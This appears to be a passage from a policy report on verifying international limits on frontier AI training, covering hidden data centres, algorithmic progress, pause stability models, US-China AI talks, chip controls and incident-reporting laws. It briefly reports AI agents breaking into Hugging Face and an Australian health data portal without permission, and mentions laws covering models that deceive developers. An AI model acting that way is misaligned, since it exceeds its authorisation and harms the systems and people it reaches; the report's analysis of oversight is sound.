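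If states tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, as Scher and Thiergart propose, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would still be difficult, especially if some chips were in military data centres that neither side wanted to open.

### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

Large data centres need industrial cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. In one test, software using such images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones.

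| Size in H100 chips | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it | Help that a search needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | None for satellites |
| 10,000 | Good | None for satellites; electricity companies could help to confirm a suspicion |
| 1,000 | Much lower, because it looks like many ordinary commercial buildings | Permission to fly over the area, electricity records, and people who know about the site |
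| 100 | Poor, because it fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward sign | Mainly whistleblowers, sales records and intelligence sources |

The number of places to check also grows quickly as the sites get smaller. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine each one. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 chips need, and in the United States alone, millions of other businesses use similar amounts of electricity.

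A government that deliberately hid a site would make the search harder. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could then rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one near 100,000 would be difficult to hide. This conclusion is cautious, and the evidence for it is thin. The 10,000-chip figure for satellite detection comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

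Hidden sites matter more when the limit is lower. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1,000 chips would need almost eight years, so a limit of 10²⁶ is fairly safe from small secret sites. But the published proposals that name a figure range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest training run they would allow. At 10²⁴, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month. A stricter limit keeps AI further from danger, but states would have to find much smaller sites to enforce it.

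### Why a fixed limit wears away

Even a perfectly enforced limit on hardware would lose its effect over time if research continued. Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, a trend known as algorithmic progress. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a company could eventually train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without crossing the threshold, and somebody else could train one on a cluster too small to monitor.

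Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of r each year, and the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same, it will take 100,000/rᵗ chips after t years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 25 months |
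| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 | 7 months |

After two years, satellites could still find most such projects at the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest the project would fit in a cupboard. The threshold of 16 H100 chips proposed by Scher and colleagues would hold for about eight years at the slowest rate and just over two at the fastest.

States could keep lowering the threshold as methods improved, but they would have to monitor more owners each time. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Faster chips and better ways of spreading one training run over many small sites would bring that point closer.

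### Is the rate nearer 3 or 60?

The 3-fold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models released between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated the 60-fold rate from models released between 2023 and 2025, and included later stages of training.

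MIRI picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks, found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast the required compute fell. It repeated this for a series of scores and took a weighted average of the rates on a logarithmic scale.

The individual rates ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16. The 30,000-fold rate came from models released within seven months of one another, and without it the same average would be about 25. MIRI expected a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200. One critic, commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, said that such a wide spread was a sign of an unreliable method, but agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress.

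The two figures also describe different things. MIRI measured how quickly others catch up after somebody has reached a capability. Followers know it is possible, may learn how it was done, and can train a cheaper model on the first one's outputs. A developer trying to reach a new capability has none of this help. The fast rate is therefore a better guide to how quickly an existing dangerous model would become cheap to reproduce, and a slower rate probably applies to a capability that the agreement has kept everyone from reaching.

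Other estimates fall mostly between the two. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three separate sources put it at about 3 or 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found direct estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and models trained to do well on benchmarks can look more capable than they are.

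Some of the measured progress might stop once states capped compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

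If most progress works this way, a small secret cluster would benefit less from new methods than a large data centre does. That would help a treaty, but the researchers ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. They also left out improvements in data, which Epoch AI's author considers a major source of progress.

Automated research could instead speed up the erosion, even if nobody bought another chip. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that improve AI while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Progress accelerates only if AI takes over more research tasks fast enough and the compute it needs for each task also falls fast enough. This happened in 49% of simulations, ranging from zero where efficiency improved most slowly to 85% where it improved fastest. The result depends most on the rate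 of efficiency improvement, which researchers disagree about.

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models. A treaty would restrict the latter, so it might prevent some of the acceleration in the simulations. But limiting training while letting research agents run freely would still carry a considerable risk.

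### Could states restrict the research itself?

If better methods undermine a limit on compute, states may have to limit research into them. Barnett expects any restraint that lasts more than a few months to require some restrictions on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures for governments to check that others are keeping to such restrictions.

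Scher doesn't settle which research should be off limits. The candidates include methods that make frontier models more capable, ways to train a model across scattered computers, and perhaps the design of better AI chips. Drawing the line would be hard because a university group that learns to train medical models more cheaply may also have found a cheaper way to train a frontier model.

Experiments leave little physical trace. An earlier MIRI study found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test whether an idea is useful at the frontier, which makes them easier to notice.

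People are easier to watch than small experiments. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, intelligence agencies could notice if several disappeared from public life, and governments could reward those who report a secret project. An American programme for reporting financial crime offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to the whistleblower's family, which could matter a great deal if the government was running the project.

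At companies that declare their work, software could read the code and flag forbidden research without showing trade secrets to a foreign inspector. Scher also sees promise in checking every large training run for undeclared methods. A secret laboratory might discover something on a few chips, but it would want a large data centre to exploit the discovery fully, and the check would catch it there. This would not work against a government that also had a large secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem.

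Monitoring people will become less useful as AI takes over the research, because a secret project could then operate with little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. States could monitor what AI systems are working on, which would raise fewer objections than monitoring people. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the monitoring would have to cover nearly all chips.

Ordinary scientists would bear much of the burden of such a limit. Researchers in sensitive fields might have to register their plans, submit papers for review before publication, and work on computers that record what they do. Under the strictest version, they would work in secure rooms without their own phones. Doctors already need approval before testing a drug on patients, but computer scientists are used to posting code publicly as they write it. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers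 for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research that nobody intended to ban.

In return, states could get slower progress in frontier research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If the figure is 10% and progress slows in proportion, ten years of research would bring what one year did before. At the 60-fold rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips would then still need about 44,000 after two years, instead of 28. At the 3-fold rate, it would need about 80,000.

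That is probably too hopeful. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so removing nine-tenths of them would slow progress by less than nine-tenths, and Scher calls the guess about effort "speculative". Even so, a partly successful restriction could keep a compute threshold effective for years longer.

### How long could a mutual pause hold?

An agreement can also weaken even if both sides keep it and nobody finds a better training method. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable but continue to build data centres, and their compute doubles every six months.

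If the follower secretly starts again on the first day of the limit, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it waits a year, it has more compute and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed by then, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond.

Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. The example gives each of them the following payoffs:

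| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances, and the rival never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country starts racing again and both get 1.0. Suppose that monitoring would produce m findings a month on average, at random times, and that the victim has w months to respond. The chance that inspectors find nothing in time is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay when

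2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw), which means mw ≥ 0.383.

If the time to respond halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring. Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and each gains only 1.5 from a pause over a race. So m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056, and the agreement needs a response time of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both governments would prefer a race to a pause with the monitoring it requires.

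Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
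| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Joint safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. The 31.8 months come from cheaper monitoring alone. The model stops applying at that point, because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months and a country that began to cheat after month 31.8 would not catch up before then.

The last row of the table is worrying for the United States and China. Gan assumes that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader and is weak on its own, so it slows down once the leader stops. If learning supplied only 41% and the follower's own research supplied the rest, the pause could hold for just 2.5 months. Export controls on chips could therefore lengthen a pause by keeping the follower weak, although China would have little reason to welcome an agreement that depended on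 keeping it weak.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The payoffs assume a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race. Gan's simulation of AI development, which also supplies the catch-up times, puts these risks at about 2% and 80%.

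When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not resume racing even after catching the follower breaking the pause. The leader's threat to do so becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the simulation, where a race carries a 28% risk, the pause fails almost immediately because the two countries gain too little from it.

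Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, but in the example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a military attack. The inspectors in the example also never raise a false alarm or learn anything that would help one country attack the other, a danger that Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

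The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If compute keeps growing during a pause, a cheat can move faster later, and an inspection schedule that is adequate in the first month may be too slow in the twentieth. Negotiators could plan for this by requiring faster detection every year or by ending the pause sooner. They could also limit compute growth, which Gan takes as given. Any improvement in training methods during the pause would also shorten the catch-up time further.

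### Is the chance to restrain AI disappearing?

Barnett argues that governments which see no need for restraint today should still protect their ability to impose it later. Slowing AI down would take much the same monitoring as stopping it, he writes, so the argument applies to pacing as well as to a halt. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose that ability and judges how easily they could recover:

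| Could governments recover? | Examples |
|---|---|
| Yes | States refuse inspections; AI companies gain too much political influence; somebody defeats the monitoring of chips |
| With difficulty | Chips spread to too many places; chip production spreads to more companies; society comes to depend on ever better AI |
| Almost impossible | Researchers discover much more efficient methods; a company trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights leak |

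The political obstacles are mostly in the first row and the technical ones in the last. A new president or a frightening accident could change a government's position on inspections within weeks, but researchers can't unlearn a method. Restraint is also far easier before a dangerous model exists, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it afterwards takes only a few. The weights may take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

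Some facts count against the idea that time is running out. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, and companies are building even larger ones, which satellites can see. Few companies make advanced chips, and new factories take years to build. Barnett accepts that these facts make tracking easier, but replies that the absolute number of chips elsewhere also matters. Even if the United States had 95% of all chips, the other 5% could be enough for a forbidden training run.

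He also concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. That argument would be weak by itself, because people could make it at any time about almost any technology. It is stronger here because the measures he recommends would not stop AI development. Governments would find out where existing chips are, keep chipmaking concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with rivals.

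Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so they unsurprisingly find the case for preparing persuasive. But someone who favours only a modest slowdown could support most of the same list, as could someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated but wants to be able to change course if that view proves wrong.

The measures still have drawbacks. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would make chips easier to count but give the largest cloud companies more power over everyone else. He would also require the next generation of chips to report their location securely to work. Until such a rule takes effect, every chip sold without this feature adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find by other means.

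## What have the United States and China agreed to, and what have they refused?

The United States and China have gone roughly as far as the last measure on Barnett's list, exchanging information with rivals. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks about AI risks and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has publicly offered to limit what its companies train, or how quickly.

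### The talks and the incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the Trump administration's dealings with China, proposed the channel to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal left out export controls on AI chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the final evening, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two outcomes. The White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua used "artificial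 intelligence".

The two governments therefore agree on what they announced, but on few details. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what a warning would contain. Two months later, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times described the channel more cautiously, as something the two sides had agreed in principle to explore.

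American specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for a warning between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that each government warn the other when an AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because it did little damage. A low threshold would give each side more warning of dangerous behaviour, but each would also have to reveal more about its own companies' failures. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their companies to report incidents.

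The Cold War offers a somewhat encouraging precedent. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They were already negotiating limits on missiles in the SALT talks when they reached this agreement, and the first limits followed eight months later. But the United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on AI.

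China's record with crisis lines is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A crisis line helps only if someone answers it, so Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two countries to get used to talking before a crisis.

The two governments have been slow to establish regular talks on AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but never held a second round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry now counts a session in September 2026 as the first under a new arrangement. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and He chaired that session and that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next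 one. Press reports up to 4 December leave it unclear whether the November session took place.

The September session was part of the two countries' trade consultations. This gives AI a regular place in talks that both governments value, but also exposes the AI dialogue to disputes over other issues. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 and that Washington accuses Beijing of failing to ease supplies of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily stop too.

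In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

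Exchanging practices falls short of the second level of Amodei's plan, in which states would run common tests before release. Each government would learn how the other looks for danger but would still decide for itself what counts as dangerous and whether to release the model. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires companies to register many AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public, though mainly to control their content. The two governments could discuss such duties without revealing how their best models work.

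### What did Trump and Xi agree about weapons?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

The understanding does not appear in any of the written statements released after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Foreign Ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The public evidence for a military agreement is therefore mostly Bessent's word. Biden and Xi had already agreed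 in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of operation, but he did not explain what counts as human involvement. It could mean that a commander must approve every strike, or that a commander approves a whole operation once and leaves the rest to software.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than an enemy. He warned that under the pressure of war, commanders without clear limits could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would then be present without deciding much. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how compliance checks would work. A satellite cannot show whether an officer chose a target or accepted the machine's choice,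 and neither army is likely to show the other its command software.

The promise is useful mainly as a statement that both leaders consider some uses of AI too dangerous. They give up little by making it, since neither wants software to start a war without his permission. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The incident channel and the exchange of testing practices also have little to do with competition. Pacing would affect the competition directly, so agreement on these easier subjects is little evidence of whether the two governments would accept it.

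### Why Washington refuses to slow down

At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called AI "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Earlier, in February 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

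Yet Trump sounded more flexible when he talked about Xi. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He told reporters at the White House that the two countries would have some "joint guardrails". But he ruled out regulations that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and said that "whoever wins SI wins".

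These statements are compatible if Trump objects mainly to international bodies and expensive rules. He might then accept a few safety measures agreed directly with Xi, as long as the United States kept its lead. Amodei's first level, a ban on plainly dangerous uses, might meet that condition, but a speed limit on AI research almost certainly would not, because it would delay the models that Trump expects to decide the contest.

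Bessent argues against slowing down because, he says, AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. A better model can help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers discover them. But the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's agents, and VOA reports that Australia blamed another OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. Staying ahead of China does not protect against accidents with American models, and it may make them more likely if it leaves less time for testing.

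Some American politicians want much more than guardrails. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest results of the September summit might be nearly the most that the US-China relationship could allow. He argued that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that racing is most tempting when rivals are nearly level.

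### What does Beijing want?

Beijing presents itself as willing to talk about safety. A government spokesperson said in late September that China would continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and its account of the Shenzhen meeting called for more coordination on AI risks. But Beijing rejects an arrangement that would keep China behind.

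Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called Amodei's plan a bid for American hegemony. This was not a government decision, but Chinese ministries have made much the same accusation about chip controls. On 1 December, the Commerce Ministry called new American rules on advanced semiconductors and remote access to computing power an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned the creation of a "technological iron curtain".

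China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups and trade barriers that hold other countries back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China would host in Shanghai. On this view, a slowdown designed by the leading country and its allies would preserve an unfair distribution of power.

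Support for open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, follows from the same principles. A country without a leading AI company can run such a model on its own computers, adapt it to its own languages, and keep using it even if a foreign government objects. China also benefits directly, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba attract users and programmers abroad by releasing their models, and American export controls cannot stop people from downloading them.

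Open release would complicate some agreements more than others. States could still limit the compute used to train a model, because inspectors would do their work before the developer published it. But once the weights were public, states could not enforce a rule on who may use a dangerous model, or withdraw a faulty one. Beijing is not committed to releasing everything, and Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that it has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. Both governments therefore accept that some AI is too dangerous to share freely, which gives them at least one shared concern to discuss.

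Beijing has reason to suspect pacing, because Amodei's plan is to preserve the American lead and negotiate from strength. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would give up little and ask China to accept permanent second place. But Amodei also asks American companies to slow down first and to let in evaluators, and a plan meant only to contain China would need neither.

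### Chip controls as an obstacle and a lever

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, for national security reasons. Supporters of pacing AI development also value the controls because they preserve a lead that could give American companies time for testing and safeguards.

American industry could use its lead in AI to be more careful, but someone would have to decide to give up part of that lead. Bessent says that the United States is ahead and "must stay ahead", so the government that protects the lead intends to keep it. As long as that is official policy, China has no reason to think that a larger lead will make American industry more careful.

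The timing of the latest controls made this worse. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China.

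Domestic politics had made some tightening likely. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Smuggled chips would also add to the undeclared stock that inspectors would have to find under an agreement.

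In principle, the United States could offer China chips in return for accepting inspections, along the lines Belfield proposes. China might value such an offer, since the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. The exchange could be gradual, with more chips for each stage of inspection, which would avoid the old quarrel about whether to inspect or disarm first. But China would keep any chips sold early if the agreement failed, so American negotiators would want to start with a small number or with chips that inspectors could monitor.

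The offer is probably losing value. China can already buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" because Chinese companies want to build their own. Alibaba says it is training the next generation of its Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would leave the United States with something to trade for some time, mainly chips more advanced than the H200. If he is wrong, the United States could lose most of this leverage before negotiations begin.

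The controls may slow Chinese AI now, but by pushing Chinese companies to build a separate chip supply, they may also make a later agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could not track Chinese chips from the factory without China's help.

Neither government seems ready to trade looser chip controls for a limit on AI. The United States left chip controls out of its September proposal, and China did not mention them in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. Leaving them out makes it easier to discuss accidents, on which the two sides have similar interests, but it also removes the most obvious thing the United States could offer China for accepting a limit.

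The American lead depends partly on decisions by an ally, the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposes an American bill that would tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, and insists that export controls are for the Netherlands to decide, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A deal that offered China this equipment, or threatened to withhold it, would need Dutch cooperation.

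Companies can face conflicting legal demands from the two countries. On 30 November, the American government warned businesses that China could use new regulations to seize their assets there if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the regulations were defensive and that law-abiding companies had nothing to fear. Any agreement that relied on companies to hand over information or refuse customers would have to protect them from punishment by the other country.

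### Could another forum set a limit?

Most countries have no frontier AI company, but they would share the harm from a serious accident. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies to give them a voice: a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises AI research each year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views. The Dialogue's meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The General Assembly confined both bodies to non-military AI and told the panel not to prescribe policy. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the experts, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

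The panel could still contribute to an agreement. Gan reaches a different conclusion from Katzke and Futerman partly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous racing is, and governments probably disagree about this even more. A joint assessment by scientists from many countries, including the United States and China, might bring the governments' estimates closer together, but it would not give either country the power to make the other act on those estimates.

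Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, founded a network of national AI testing institutes in November 2024. The institutes compare methods and have jointly tested models, so they could help write the tests that an agreement on pre-release safety would need. But the network cannot order a company to stop, and China is not a member.

The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every member of the United Nations. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it about AI on 23 September 2026, but a briefing creates no obligations. In 2004, the Council's Resolution 1540 required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could pass a similar resolution on the use of AI to make biological weapons. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and the United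 States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it. The Council could therefore extend an agreement between the United States and China to other countries, but could not impose one on either of them.

| Forum | What it can do | Could it carry a binding limit? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence on non-military AI | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Let governments compare policies | No |
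| Network of testing institutes | Develop and compare tests | No, but it could supply the methods for checking one |
| G20, a group of large economies | Issue leaders' declarations | No, because these are political promises |
| UN Security Council | Bind all UN members | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes it |
| Agreement between the United States and China | Bind the two leading AI powers | Yes, if they write it as a legal commitment |

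Some binding rules on AI already exist. The European Union can fine companies that sell powerful models in Europe without meeting EU safety requirements, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a model at home. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no limit on what AI can do.

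The United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on the responsible use of AI in war at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of 85 countries signed it. El Balad reports that China has since joined the Netherlands in calling for international rules on military AI and a role for the UN. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, called their joint statement a very positive signal. But China did not specify any limit on its own forces, and accepting one would be harder than supporting rules in general.

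A limit on frontier training would therefore have to start with the United States and China, and other states could join later. The United States could enter it through an executive agreement approved by ordinary majorities in Congress, as it did with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, instead of a treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Trump could also make a political promise to Xi without asking Congress, but his successor could drop it just as easily.

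Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. There is little sign that the G20 itself will write rules for AI. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that the United States had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two leaders. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether officials could turn the leaders' earlier agreements into working arrangements, so that presidents no longer had to settle every dispute. For AI, officials could begin by deciding which incidents each government must report.

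## How could company oversight and international inspection be joined?

Governments can report only the incidents they hear about. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argued in October 2026 that the channel between the United States and China would carry little information, because leading AI companies in both countries do not yet provide what it would need.

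To see where information might get lost, suppose the two countries have agreed to the 10²⁶ FLOP limit from the earlier example. An outside evaluator working at an American company finds records of a training run that used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the agreement to work, that finding has to reach the US government and then the Chinese government, and both have to believe it.

### From the evaluator to the US government

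The evaluator first reports to the company, and a contract that the company helped write determines what happens next. METR may publish its findings about Anthropic with limited cuts, while the assessors at OpenAI have narrower rights. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, who would also have a duty to report. An auditor who found a violation would then have less reason to fear losing a client.

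An evaluator who goes to the authorities without the company's consent has little protection. Under California's SB 53, companies may not punish employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger. But an embedded evaluator is employed by another organisation, so the law probably does not protect them.

The company itself may have no duty to report either. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would do so, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Some states and the European Union have gone further:

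| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice suggests five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

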